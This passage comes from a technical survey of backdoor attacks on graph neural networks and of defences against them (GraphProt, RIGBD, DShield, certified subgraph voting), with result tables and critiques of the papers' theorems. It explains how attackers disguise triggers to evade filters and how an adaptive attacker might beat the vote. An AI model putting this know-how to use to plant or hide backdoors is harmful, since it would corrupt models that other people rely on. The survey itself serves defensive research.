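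Comparing nodes with their neighbours can still expose SPEAR on some datasets. On OGB-arxiv, poisoned nodes had an average similarity to their neighbours of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes. On Flickr, the averages were 0.31 and 0.32, so the same measurement would be almost useless.

### The cost of blending in

Early attacks got much of their strength from unusual features, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that disguising a trigger weakens it if the attacker changes nothing else. With the in-distribution constraint alone, their ASR did not match GTA's or UGBA's, and a heavier constraint reduced it further. They recovered the loss by training triggers to affect different hosts more uniformly and to move each host's internal vector closer to those of the target class.

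After these changes, the attack lost little by making its triggers resemble clean data. Without a defence, and averaged over three types of GNN, DPGBA's ASR was slightly higher than UGBA's on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, and three percentage points lower on OGB-arxiv. DPGBA took 61 seconds to train on OGB-arxiv, compared with 42 for UGBA. UGBA had higher ASRs than GTA in Dai and colleagues' experiments, but it also chooses more carefully which nodes to poison, so making its triggers similar to the host may still have lowered its ASR.

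The 2025 attacks show a similar trade-off. In ABARC's graph-level version, the ASR fell as the required similarity to the original graph rose from 0.3 to 0.99. The node-level version was barely affected, perhaps because its nodes have so many features that changing some has little effect on overall similarity. Xia and colleagues found that tighter limits on feature changes weakened CGBA, but greater similarity to neighbours sometimes strengthened it. They suggest this is because a poisoned node's neighbours often belong to the target class too, so resembling them adds evidence for the target label.

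An attacker can't keep a strong backdoor and make the distance between triggered and clean inputs small on every measurement. The total variation limit also applies to the backdoored model, because the inputs it assigns to the target label form a set $S$. If the model gives that label to 95% of triggered inputs and 20% of clean ones, the distance between complete triggered and clean inputs must be at least 0.75. DPGBA and CGBA therefore leave a large difference between the two, even if the filters in these experiments did not measure it.

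Many inputs that receive the target label really belong to the target class, so the defender must separate them from triggered inputs. A high ASR does not guarantee any minimum distance between the two groups. In the extreme case, a trigger looks just like ordinary evidence for the target class. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* notes that triggers which imitate the target class's usual neighbours can mislead even a model trained on clean data. Removing poisoned examples and retraining would not stop such an attack, because the attack does not need a backdoor.

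Some of DPGBA's success could come from this effect, since its triggers pull hosts towards the target class. Measuring the ASR of the same triggers on an unpoisoned model would settle the question, but the main result tables for UGBA and DPGBA include only clean accuracy for unpoisoned models.

### Little evidence on graph classification

UGBA, DPGBA and CGBA were built for node classification and tested only on it. Dai and colleagues leave graph classification to future work, as does *DMGNN*. *BadImplant* (2026) observes that most research on graph backdoors concerns node classification, and that almost all attacks on graph classification replace a subgraph, as the earliest ones did.

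ABARC is the exception here, but Dong and colleagues tested its graph-level version only against smoothing and Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small shortcut. Neural Cleanse showed a clear difference between classes for SBA, but its results for ABARC resembled those for an unpoisoned model. Neither defence deletes nodes because they look unusual. Zheng and colleagues came closer when they pruned dissimilar edges to stop Motif-Backdoor, but that attack doesn't change node features, so their result provides little evidence about triggers with carefully matched features.

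The node-level results may not carry over to small graphs. Discarding the worst-reconstructed 3% of nodes removes about 590 from PubMed but less than one from a 30-node molecule. The defender would need either a threshold learned from many graphs or a larger cut, which risks removing the evidence for the correct label. However, a trigger that fills a fifth of the molecule contains six nodes, and six slightly unusual nodes can be much easier to detect together than one alone.

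Molecules have only a few common atom types, so an attacker can match the features of clean nodes exactly by using carbon. Bonds are harder to disguise because they must pass chemical validity checks that many triggers fail.

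## Filtering followed by a vote over subgraphs, 2024 to 2025

A filter that misses some trigger nodes can still help if a later step handles the rest. GraphProt deletes suspicious nodes from a test graph, samples several small subgraphs from what remains, classifies each with the model and returns the most common label. *GraphProt* describes the filter's goal as reducing obvious anomalies as far as possible, "not full removal", which leaves the vote to deal with those that remain. *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the intended setting, in which a business serves its users with a third party's model and a malicious user submits an input containing the trigger.

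### Splitting a graph by its edges

GraphProt's filter divides the nodes into two groups twice, once by their edges and once by their features. For the edges it uses spectral clustering, which looks for a division that cuts few edges. The standard method gives each node $i$ a number $x_i$ and chooses the numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E} (x_i - x_j)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i x_i = 0, \quad \sum_i x_i^2 = 1$$

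where $E$ is the set of edges. Each edge adds to the sum if its two ends have different numbers, so closely linked nodes get similar ones. The two constraints rule out giving every node the same number. The solution is the eigenvector of the matrix $D - A$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has the node degrees on its diagonal.

For two triangles joined by one edge, the numbers are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.26 in one triangle and −0.26, −0.46 and −0.46 in the other. Splitting the nodes at zero cuts only the joining edge. To find more than two clusters, the method computes several eigenvectors, which give each node several coordinates, and groups the nodes with k-means.

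Spectral clustering can isolate a trigger that has few links to the rest of the graph, but the random attack of Zhang and colleagues (SBA) doesn't produce such triggers. In a 30-node molecule with the average number of bonds in NCI1, five random nodes have about nine edges to the other 25, and the attack leaves those edges in place. Separating the trigger would cut all nine, whereas splitting the molecule at a chain might cut only one. Spectral clustering also favours groups of similar size, so it would probably split the molecule roughly in half.

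Attacks that add new nodes may be easier to isolate. *BadImplant* attaches a whole trigger subgraph to the original graph, and on graphs made from CIFAR-10 images, a single connecting edge was enough for an ASR above 99.8%. Spectral clustering is designed to find weak connections like this edge, but nobody has reported testing GraphProt against this attack.

### Deleting only what both clusterings flag

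GraphProt clusters the features with a two-component Gaussian mixture, much as BloGBaD's filter does. It treats the smaller group from each clustering as suspicious and deletes only the nodes that are in both of these groups.

This protects clean graphs, which also have a smaller group in each clustering. Suppose a clean graph has 30 nodes, and clustering by edges puts 12 in the smaller group while clustering by features puts seven there. If the two clusterings are unrelated, the smaller groups share about three nodes, so the filter deletes about three instead of seven or 12.

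The same rule also leaves trigger nodes in place, because the filter can never delete more of the trigger than the less successful clustering finds. If clustering by features finds all five trigger nodes but the smaller group by edges is an unrelated set of 12, the filter deletes only about two of the five. A trigger that rewires atoms without changing their features is even harder to catch, because its nodes fall into the smaller feature group only by chance.

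### Three ways to sample subgraphs

GraphProt has three variants, which differ in how they sample subgraphs from the filtered graph. The main experiments use five subgraphs per input.

GraphProt-R picks a random 20% of the nodes and keeps all the edges among them. In the 30-node molecule, that gives six atoms with about one bond among them on average.

GraphProt-T also uses spectral clustering, but it divides the filtered graph into many clusters and picks one random node from each. The number of clusters is the number of nodes divided by the number of subgraphs, rounded down. With 30 nodes and five subgraphs, there are six clusters, so each subgraph again has six nodes, but they come from different parts of the graph.

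GraphProt-TF samples nodes as GraphProt-T does, then keeps a random 80% of the feature dimensions and sets the others to zero. This can disable a trigger that depends on a particular combination of feature values.

An average molecule in the AIDS dataset has 15.69 atoms, so each of these subgraphs has only three. Yet GraphProt-T's clean accuracy on AIDS was only 1.9 percentage points below that of an unpoisoned GCN. A model that can label a molecule from three scattered atoms probably relies on simple cues, such as which elements are present. Accuracy could fall much further on a task that depends on how the atoms are arranged.

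### Why a vote tolerates leftover trigger nodes

A small subgraph rarely contains the whole trigger. If GraphProt-R draws six nodes from a 30-node graph with a five-node trigger, 30% of subgraphs contain no trigger node and 45% contain exactly one, so three quarters contain no trigger edge. The chance of drawing all five trigger nodes is about 1 in 24,000.

Whether this defeats the attack depends on how much of the trigger a subgraph must contain to activate the backdoor. The table assumes a two-class task in which a subgraph gets the target label if it contains enough trigger nodes and the correct label otherwise. The attacker needs three of the five votes. In the last column, the filter has already deleted two trigger nodes and no clean ones.

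| Trigger nodes needed to activate the backdoor | Subgraphs that get the target label | Attack wins the vote, no filter | Attack wins the vote, two trigger nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 84% | 42% |
| Two | 25% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Three | 4% | 0.07% | Almost never |

An incomplete filter can still help, because deleting two of five trigger nodes reduces the attacker's success from 11% to 0.4% in the middle row. But if a single node with unusual features activates the backdoor, the attack often still succeeds after both steps. ABARC, which spreads plausible feature changes over a fifth of the nodes, might be such an attack, since it resisted randomised smoothing well.

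GraphProt-T makes the difference more extreme. If the five trigger nodes form a cluster with no clean nodes in it, every subgraph contains exactly one of them, so a trigger that needs only a single node always works and one that needs an edge never does.

Voting over altered copies of a graph does little to stop a backdoor if each copy keeps the trigger. *BadImplant* was tested against a vote over 100 copies that had random noise added to their node features but kept every node and edge. On graphs made from MNIST images of handwritten digits, the average ASR stayed above 90% even when the noise reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. On two sets of Reddit discussion graphs, where the only feature is node degree, it stayed at about 99% at every noise level.

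Random sampling also lets an attacker try again. If the attack wins 11% of votes and the defender draws new subgraphs each time, an attacker who submits the same graph ten times has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender would prevent this by always drawing the same subgraphs from the same graph, though the attacker might get around that by changing the graph slightly.

### Results on six datasets

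*GraphProt* tests the three variants on AIDS, ENZYMES, DHFR (another set of molecules), NCI1, PROTEINS and COLLAB. It trains the backdoored model on two thirds of each dataset. The attacks are SBA, Motif-Backdoor and GTA, which generates a trigger for each graph. All three use five-node triggers. GTA targets a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which aggregates features from a sample of each node's neighbours. The other two attacks target only the GCN.

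The comparison includes GNNsecurer (the seven-metric detector of Downer and colleagues) and fine-pruning, which removes some of the model's parameters and then fine-tunes the model. It also includes the smoothing method from *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020), designed to guarantee predictions against added or deleted edges. All three assume more access to the model than GraphProt does.

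The table gives ASRs averaged over the six datasets. The last column is the loss of clean accuracy relative to an unpoisoned model, averaged over all 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

| | GTA, GCN | GTA, GraphSAGE | GTA, GAT | SBA, GCN | Motif, GCN | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no defence | 94.2% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 72.5% | 89.8% | 1.5 |
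| Unpoisoned model, no defence | 15.6% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 0 |
| GNNsecurer | 22.7% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 6.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 28.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 10.7 |
| Smoothing | 37.8% | 43.3% | 38.4% | 26.1% | 31.1% | 1.0 |
| GraphProt-R | 20.7% | 23.5% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 20.2% | 3.9 |
| GraphProt-T | 15.0% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 11.9% | 15.0% | 3.3 |
| GraphProt-TF | 14.1% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 18.8% | 18.0% | 6.3 |

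GraphProt-T is the best variant overall. Against GTA, it reduces the average ASR to about the unpoisoned level and lowers clean accuracy less than the other two variants do. The backdoored model had already lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so the defence itself accounts for only about 1.8 points of the drop. GraphProt-T's advantage over GraphProt-R is largest against SBA, perhaps because nodes in a dense trigger often fall into the same cluster.

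GraphProt-TF achieved the lowest ASR in any of the tests, reducing it from 99.8% to 5.8% on AIDS, compared with 16.5% for the unpoisoned GCN. It also reduced clean accuracy by 4.9 points. GraphProt-T reduced ASR to 14.2% on the same dataset. On other datasets, GraphProt-TF often did worse than GraphProt-T, and its loss of clean accuracy reached 9.1 points on ENZYMES with GraphSAGE.

Against SBA and Motif-Backdoor, GraphProt-T left the ASR above the unpoisoned baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by about six or seven points on average. Some of this gap may be ordinary error, since a model given only six atoms will sometimes predict the target label by mistake, but *GraphProt* doesn't test an unpoisoned model with the same defence.

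Some averages quoted in the paper's text don't match its tables. For GTA, the text gives an average clean-accuracy loss of 9.7 points for GNNsecurer and 8.0 for fine-pruning, but the table entries average 5.9 and 10.0, so GNNsecurer loses less accuracy than fine-pruning. The ASRs that the text presents as averages over SBA and Motif-Backdoor are averages over SBA alone.

The comparison with GNNsecurer is also hard to interpret. Downer and colleagues designed their method to find poisoned training graphs, and *GraphProt* doesn't explain how flagging those graphs lowered the ASR at test time.

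### Larger triggers and the filter on its own

A five-node trigger is small for some of these datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, the COLLAB trigger had about 15 nodes. On average, a 20% sample of a 75-node graph contains one node of a five-node trigger but three nodes of a 15-node trigger.

*GraphProt* tests triggers of one to ten nodes, but only for GTA on AIDS. The ASR rises with trigger size for all three variants, with a sharp increase at about eight nodes, or half of an average molecule. GraphProt-TF is the least affected, which the paper attributes to randomly removing features. Clean accuracy varies by less than three points.

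The filter's rule could contribute to the sharp rise. The rule treats the smaller group of nodes as the trigger, so once the trigger makes up more than half of the graph, the filter would delete clean nodes and keep the trigger even if the clustering were perfect. Each subgraph would also contain more trigger nodes.

Other changes mattered less. Four kinds of SBA trigger, including a complete subgraph, gave similar results. On AIDS, using more subgraphs lowered the ASR and raised clean accuracy until the results levelled off. For GraphProt-R, a higher sampling rate raised both clean accuracy and ASR, so 20% was a compromise.

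None of the reported figures measures the filter's effect alone. The closest test is GraphProt-R with a sampling rate of 100%, where every subgraph is the whole filtered graph and all the votes are the same. The paper plots results for rates up to 100% but doesn't state the ASR at 100%. It also reports no results for voting without filtering, so the experiments can't show how much each step contributes. Against SBA and Motif-Backdoor, which don't alter node features directly, voting probably accounts for most of the defense's effect.

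The tests also don't include attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker could add fragments of the trigger to training graphs and also give those graphs the target label, so that one or two trigger nodes are enough to activate the backdoor. *GraphProt* acknowledges that its resistance to adaptive attacks is uncertain and offers a mathematical guarantee instead.

### How many trigger nodes the vote can provably tolerate

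The certificate applies to GraphProt-R. Suppose an attacker changes the features of $r$ existing nodes and the edges among them in a graph of $n$ nodes. Each subgraph comes from $s$ random draws, and the same node can come up more than once. The chance that a subgraph misses all the trigger nodes is

$$q = \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s$$

Let $p_A$ be the chance that a random subgraph of the clean graph gets the winning label, $A$, and let $p_B$ be the chance for the runner-up, $B$. As in the certificate for randomised smoothing, subgraphs that miss the trigger keep their labels. In the worst case, every other subgraph that voted for $A$ switches, and every subgraph containing a trigger node votes for $B$. The new chances, marked with a prime, therefore satisfy

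$$p_A' \ge p_A - (1-q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_B' \le p_B + (1-q)$$

Label $A$ is sure to stay ahead if the lower limit for $A$ is above the upper limit for $B$, which rearranges to

$$2q > 2 - (p_A - p_B)$$

If $A$ gets 90% of the votes and $B$ gets 10% on the 30-node graph with six draws, the gap is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 1.2. With two trigger nodes, $q$ is 0.66 and $2q$ is 1.32, so the vote is safe. With three, $2q$ is 1.06, which is below 1.2. The certificate therefore covers at most two trigger nodes, fewer than the five in the running example.

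Theorem 2 in the accepted conference version of *GraphProt* has a weaker condition, with 1 instead of 2 on the right-hand side (plus tiny rounding terms). This can't be correct, because it would certify up to nine trigger nodes in the same example, and five could be enough to change the result. With five trigger nodes, 66.5% of subgraphs contain at least one. If all of those vote for $B$, the share for $A$ could fall from 90% to 23.5%, and $B$ would win. Theorem 1 in the same paper, which also allows for added nodes, gives 2 when the number of nodes stays the same.

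Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) prove a result of the same form in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They train many models on random subsamples of a training set and take a vote, so poisoned training examples correspond to trigger nodes. Their formula for modified examples also has the 2 and gives two nodes in the running example. They prove that certifying a larger number requires further assumptions about how the models learn.

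With a sampling rate of 20%, even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to more than three changed nodes in any graph of 15 or more nodes. The five-node triggers in the main experiments are mostly outside the guarantee, so the low attack success rates there are purely experimental results.

*GraphProt* reports that, at this rate, 36.0% of clean AIDS graphs and 24.1% of clean NCI1 graphs had correct predictions that satisfied the condition in Theorem 1. For triggered graphs and Theorem 2, the shares were 56.4% on AIDS and 40.3% on NCI1. If the experiment used Theorem 2's condition as printed, the figures for triggered graphs are too high.

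### What the certificate leaves out

The theorems assume that subgraphs are sampled from the original graph, while GraphProt samples them from the filtered one. The proof needs subgraphs that miss the trigger to be the same before and after the attack, and the filter can break this condition. Changing a few edges might change how spectral clustering divides the whole graph, which could lead the filter to delete different clean nodes. A proof for the full defence would have to bound how much a small trigger can change the filter's output. As stated, the guarantee applies to GraphProt-R without its filter, and GraphProt-T, which did best in the experiments, has no certificate.

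Five votes are also too few to use the guarantee. The defender doesn't know $p_A$ and has to estimate it from the votes. Jia and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds, which give a limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence. If all $N$ votes agree, the simplest 95% lower bound on $p_A$ is

$$\underline{p_A} = 0.05^{1/N}$$

For five votes this is 0.55. With two classes, $p_B$ could then be as high as 0.45, and the gap of 0.10 is too small to certify even one trigger node in the 30-node graph. The defender would need eight unanimous votes to certify one node and 18 to certify two. *GraphProt* uses 1,000 subgraphs in its certificate experiments, 200 times as many queries per graph as in its main results. A customer with a limited number of queries may therefore be able to run the defence without being able to obtain the guarantee.

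### Certainty from subgraphs that don't overlap

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) studies models that several parties train together without pooling their data. Its defence uses a vote over subgraphs that needs neither a filter nor an estimate of $p_A$. It divides each test graph into subgraphs, 30 by default, using a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns a node's number into an arbitrary-looking value. Every edge and every node's features go into exactly one subgraph.

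Changing one edge or one node's features can then change at most one vote. If the winning label has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up has $T_z$, the result is safe against $m$ changes when

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

with a slightly higher limit if the winner would also win a tie. The guarantee holds with certainty because the defender counts every vote. A result of 26 votes to 4 is safe against 10 changes, enough to cover any rewiring among five nodes if the node features stay the same. GraphProt-R can't certify that many nodes in the 30-node graph even with a unanimous vote. The guarantee does assume that the attacker leaves the node numbers alone. Someone who submits a molecule can usually list its atoms in any order, and a different order would change every subgraph.

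Getting 26 correct votes is difficult because dividing a 30-node molecule into 30 parts leaves each with about one bond and one atom's features. On Bitcoin transaction graphs, the defence certified correct predictions for 44% of clean test graphs against 13 changes, while the model's ordinary accuracy was about 72%. Using 50 subgraphs raised the certified share to 58%. The gap between certified and ordinary accuracy was also large on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Fine-tuning the model on subgraphs raised certified accuracy on these three datasets but reduced it on three others with larger or denser graphs. A customer with only black-box access to the model can't do this fine-tuning.

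The defence removed the target label from every successfully attacked test graph on all six datasets. On the four datasets with two classes, accuracy on those graphs was 100%, so every one of the graphs must have belonged to the non-target class. A model that assigned this class to every nearly empty subgraph would have scored the same. The accuracies of 96% on COLLAB and 92% on a set of Reddit graphs are stronger evidence because those datasets have three and five classes.

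## Retraining on a poisoned graph after the triggers are found, 2024 to 2025

GraphProt's defender cannot change the model, so every new input has to go through the filter and the vote. A defender who holds the poisoned training data can train a new model instead, but first has to find the triggers or the nodes they are attached to (their hosts). Four defences from 2024 and 2025 differ in how they find these and in whether they then delete the trigger, mask it or train the model to reject it.

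### Finding hosts by dropping edges

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* presents RIGBD, which looks for nodes whose predictions depend heavily on a few edges. In a backdoored model, cutting the link between a host and its trigger usually changes the host's prediction a great deal, while cutting a link to a clean neighbour changes it little. Cutting edges one at a time leaves the trigger attached if two edges join it to its host. It is also slow, taking 42.56 seconds on OGB-arxiv compared with 0.09 seconds for RIGBD's random version.

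RIGBD first trains a model on the poisoned graph, backdoor included. It then makes $K$ copies of the graph and deletes each edge in each copy with probability $\beta$. Let $p_i$ be the model's class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph and $p_i^k$ its probabilities on copy $k$. The node's score, which the paper calls its prediction variance, is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_i^k) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

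The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a two-class model gives a host the target label with probability 0.98, and this probability falls to 0.10 without the trigger. The divergence is then $0.98\log(0.98/0.10) + 0.02\log(0.02/0.90)$, or about 2.16. With $K = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$, about ten copies lose the trigger, so the host scores about 21.6. If a clean node's probabilities move from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20 in every copy, each divergence is about 0.037 and the node scores about 0.7.

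A trigger attached by two edges disappears from a quarter of the copies, which still gives a score of about 10.8. More edges would make detection harder. With five, only one copy in 32 would lose all of them, and more than half the time the trigger would stay attached in all 20 copies. The experiments test triggers attached by at most two edges.

The model that computes the scores ignores each node's own features. Its layers have the form

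$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2} A \tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors after $l$ rounds and $\tilde D$ holds the node degrees used for scaling. An ordinary GCN has $A + I$ in place of $A$, which adds a link from each node to itself. To see why this matters, take a node with the feature 15 whose four neighbours have the features 2, 4, 6 and 8. The neighbours average 5, and a random two of them also average 5 in expectation. With the node's own feature included, the average is 7 before the deletion and about 8.3 after it, so even a clean node's vector would shift systematically.

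If a copy of the graph loses all of a node's edges, RIGBD restores them. A host node whose only neighbour is the trigger would therefore keep the trigger in every copy and could escape detection.

RIGBD sorts the training nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target label. It then moves down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags every node above that pair. If the labels in order are T, T, T, A, T, T, B, A, RIGBD picks T as the target and flags the first six nodes. The defender doesn't have to guess how many nodes the attacker poisoned. However, a single clean node at the top of the list could lead RIGBD to pick the wrong target label. On unpoisoned graphs, the rule usually stops almost at once, and RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on six datasets.

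### What the theorems cover

The paper describes the method as theoretically guaranteed to distinguish hosts from clean nodes. Its analysis assumes that each node's features come from a distribution that depends only on the node's label, that the features are independent of one another, and that no feature exceeds $B$ in size. The proof of the main bound also assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours.

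Theorem 1 states that dropping edges does not change the expected output of one layer for a clean node, before the non-linear function. Theorem 2 bounds how far a single copy can stray from that expectation. If $h_i^k$ is the layer's output for node $i$ in copy $k$, and the node keeps $d$ neighbours there, then

$$P\big(\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i] \rVert \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

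where $M$ is the number of features and $\rho$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, the most by which it can stretch a vector. The bound falls as $d$ rises, so clean nodes with many neighbours should be steadier.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for typical nodes. OGB-arxiv has 128 features per node, so the longest possible output vector has length $\rho B\sqrt{128}$. A node needs at least 12 remaining neighbours for the theorem to guarantee a nonzero probability that the deviation is shorter than that vector. Limiting the deviation to a tenth of that length would take more than 1,100 neighbours. The average node has about 14, and setting $\beta = 0.5$ removes half of them, leaving about 7.

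Neither theorem concerns hosts. Theorem 3 shows only that a trigger attached by one edge is missing from $K\beta$ copies on average. The claim that its absence changes the prediction is based on experiments.

Those experiments support the claim well, even for nodes with few neighbours. With ten copies of Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours had average scores between 0.51 and 0.66, compared with 12.70 for UGBA's hosts. The gap was smaller on Texas, a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. Clean nodes there averaged up to 1.48, while hosts averaged 4.10.

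### Training against the trigger

After flagging a set of nodes $V_s$, RIGBD trains a new model $f$ from scratch. Among the labelled nodes $V_L$, it uses the ordinary classification loss $\ell$ for those it did not flag, and lowers the model's confidence in the target label $y_t$ for the flagged ones:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{v_i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} \;+\; \sum_{v_j \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\big(f(v_j), y_j\big)$$

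RIGBD leaves the triggers in the graph as examples of what the model should not treat as evidence for the target label. BloGBaD's feature penalty has a similar aim, but unlike RIGBD, which needs only the host nodes, it requires the defender to extract the trigger's features first.

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* gives two reasons for not simply deleting the flagged nodes. First, some hosts escape detection, and those left in the graph can reintroduce the backdoor. Second, some triggers work even on a model with no backdoor. When the researchers removed every DPGBA trigger from the training graph and trained a GCN on the rest, the triggers still had an ASR of 34.7% on Cora, where random guessing among seven classes would give 14.3%. On OGB-arxiv the ASR was 5.4%, against 2.5% for guessing. The Cora result confirms that part of DPGBA's success on that dataset comes from imitating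 the target class.

The table gives results for a GCN, with $K = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Recall is the share of hosts that RIGBD flagged, and precision is the share of flagged nodes that were hosts.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, RIGBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RIGBD | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 99.0% | 0.00% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
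| Cora | UGBA | 98.8% | 0.01% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Cora | DPGBA | 97.7% | 0.01% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 75.3% | 0.01% | 65.8% | 66.5% | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 98.8% | 0.01% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 95.6% | 0.00% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 90.5% | 93.9% |

RIGBD kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 0.34% on all six datasets in the paper, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points. On Flickr, it missed 30% of GTA's host nodes but still reduced the ASR to zero. Randomised smoothing left DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv at 41.2% and cut clean accuracy to 58.4%.

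The direct comparison with deletion covers only the DPGBA attack on OGB-arxiv. RIGBD found about 17.4% of the hosts when it used only two copies of the graph and a 10% chance of dropping each edge. Deleting those hosts and training normally left an attack success rate of about 80%, while training against them reduced it to 1.86%.

The paper's explanation is that RIGBD finds the most effective triggers, and that training against these also weakens the rest. But under those settings, a trigger attached by one edge has only a $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ chance of being dropped at least once. This is close to the measured recall, so the flagged hosts were probably close to a random sample of all the hosts.

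The strength of the result is therefore surprising. If 100 triggers looked identical to the model and the defender flagged 17 of them, the two parts of the loss would add up to

$$-83\log f_{y_t} + 17\log f_{y_t} = -66\log f_{y_t}$$

which is lowest when the model is certain of the target label. The missed hosts would outvote the flagged ones. In a real graph, the model may be able to fit the missed hosts by memorising their own features. Their pull then fades, while the penalty on the flagged hosts has no lower limit and keeps pushing. Another possibility is that the training code averages the two sums separately, which would give each flagged host far more weight than a missed one. Either way, a result from one attack on one dataset does not establish that finding a sixth of the hosts is generally enough.

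In a second comparison, two edges joined each trigger to its host, and RIGBD used its usual settings. After the defender deleted the flagged nodes, the ASR was almost 40% lower if they had been found by random edge dropping rather than by cutting edges one at a time. Training against the flagged nodes brought the ASR close to zero. When a single edge joined each trigger to its host, cutting edges one at a time did as well as random dropping or slightly better.

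### Comparing a model trained with labels to one trained without

RIGBD works poorly against feature-only attacks such as SPEAR. *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that also covers these attacks, including clean-label ones.

They train two models on the poisoned graph. One learns from the labels in the usual way and acquires the backdoor. The other is self-supervised, meaning it learns without labels. From two altered versions of the graph, it learns to give each node similar vectors in both, but different vectors from those of other nodes. It also learns to reconstruct node features from partly masked vectors.

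In a dirty-label attack, the attacker gives the target label to hosts from other classes. The model trained on labels places these hosts close to real members of the target class. The self-supervised model never sees the false label, so it keeps them apart. Yu and colleagues call this semantic drift and measure it for each pair of nodes with the same label:

$$D_s = \max(D_{\text{ssl}} - D_{\text{sl}},\, 0)$$

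Here $D_{\text{ssl}}$ is the squared distance between the two nodes' vectors in the self-supervised model, and $D_{\text{sl}}$ is the squared distance in the model trained with labels. If a host and a clean node have squared distances of 9 in the self-supervised model and 2 in the other, the entry is 7. For two clean nodes with squared distances of 3 and 2, it is 1.

Semantic drift is less useful against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned nodes really do belong to the target class. DShield therefore also uses gradients to find the features that support each node's label in the backdoored model. The attacker's altered features carry unusual weight, and poisoned nodes tend to rely on the same ones, which the paper calls attribute over-emphasis. After compressing these features to fewer dimensions, DShield computes a second set of distances, $D_a$, and combines the two:

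$$D = \frac{\mathrm{std}(D_s)\,D_s + \mathrm{std}(D_a)\,D_a}{\mathrm{std}(D_s) + \mathrm{std}(D_a)}$$

The standard deviation, std, gives more weight to whichever set varies more.

For each label, DShield looks for a dense cluster containing more than half of the nodes and treats the nodes outside it as suspects. This assumes the attacker has poisoned less than half of any class. Every class has outliers, and discarding them all would waste clean data, so DShield works out which labels are targets. It trains a helper model and measures how far each label's suspects lie from the centre of their class. It treats labels with outlying distances as targets and returns suspects with any other label to the clean set.

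The final model trains normally on the clean set. Yu and colleagues also add a penalty, because some triggers can fool even a model without a backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \gamma \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{flagged}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flagged}}$ is the model's average error in predicting the target label for flagged nodes, computed using only edges that touch them. Raising this error lowers the total loss, so DShield, too, trains the model against the trigger.

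The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defence for a graph convolutional network (GCN). GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are dirty-label attacks. GCBA and PerCBA are clean-label attacks that change only node features. The paper gives no DPGBA result for OGB-arxiv.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 96.2% → 0.7% | 96.5% → 0.7% | 95.2% → 0.5% | 52.1% → 0.9% |
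| UGBA | 97.5% → 1.3% | 93.3% → 2.2% | 94.8% → 3.5% | 99.4% → 0.0% |
| DPGBA | 96.2% → 2.7% | 87.4% → 0.0% | 19.9% → 0.3% | – |
| GCBA | 81.7% → 1.1% | 78.9% → 1.9% | 60.5% → 1.7% | 26.8% → 0.0% |
| PerCBA | 84.9% → 3.4% | 100% → 8.1% | 7.1% → 0.0% | 18.1% → 0.0% |

The clean-label attacks were weak on OGB-arxiv even without a defence, and so was PerCBA on Flickr, so defences are best judged on Cora and PubMed. On those two datasets, GCBA and PerCBA still had attack success rates between 69% and 99.8% after edges between dissimilar nodes were pruned.

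DShield often reduces accuracy more than RIGBD does in its own tests. Against DPGBA, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.3% on Cora and from 85.2% to 81.6% on PubMed. Against GCBA on Cora, it fell from 84.7% to 81.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute these drops to edges that joined poisoned and clean nodes before the attack, because the penalty also affects clean nodes through those edges.

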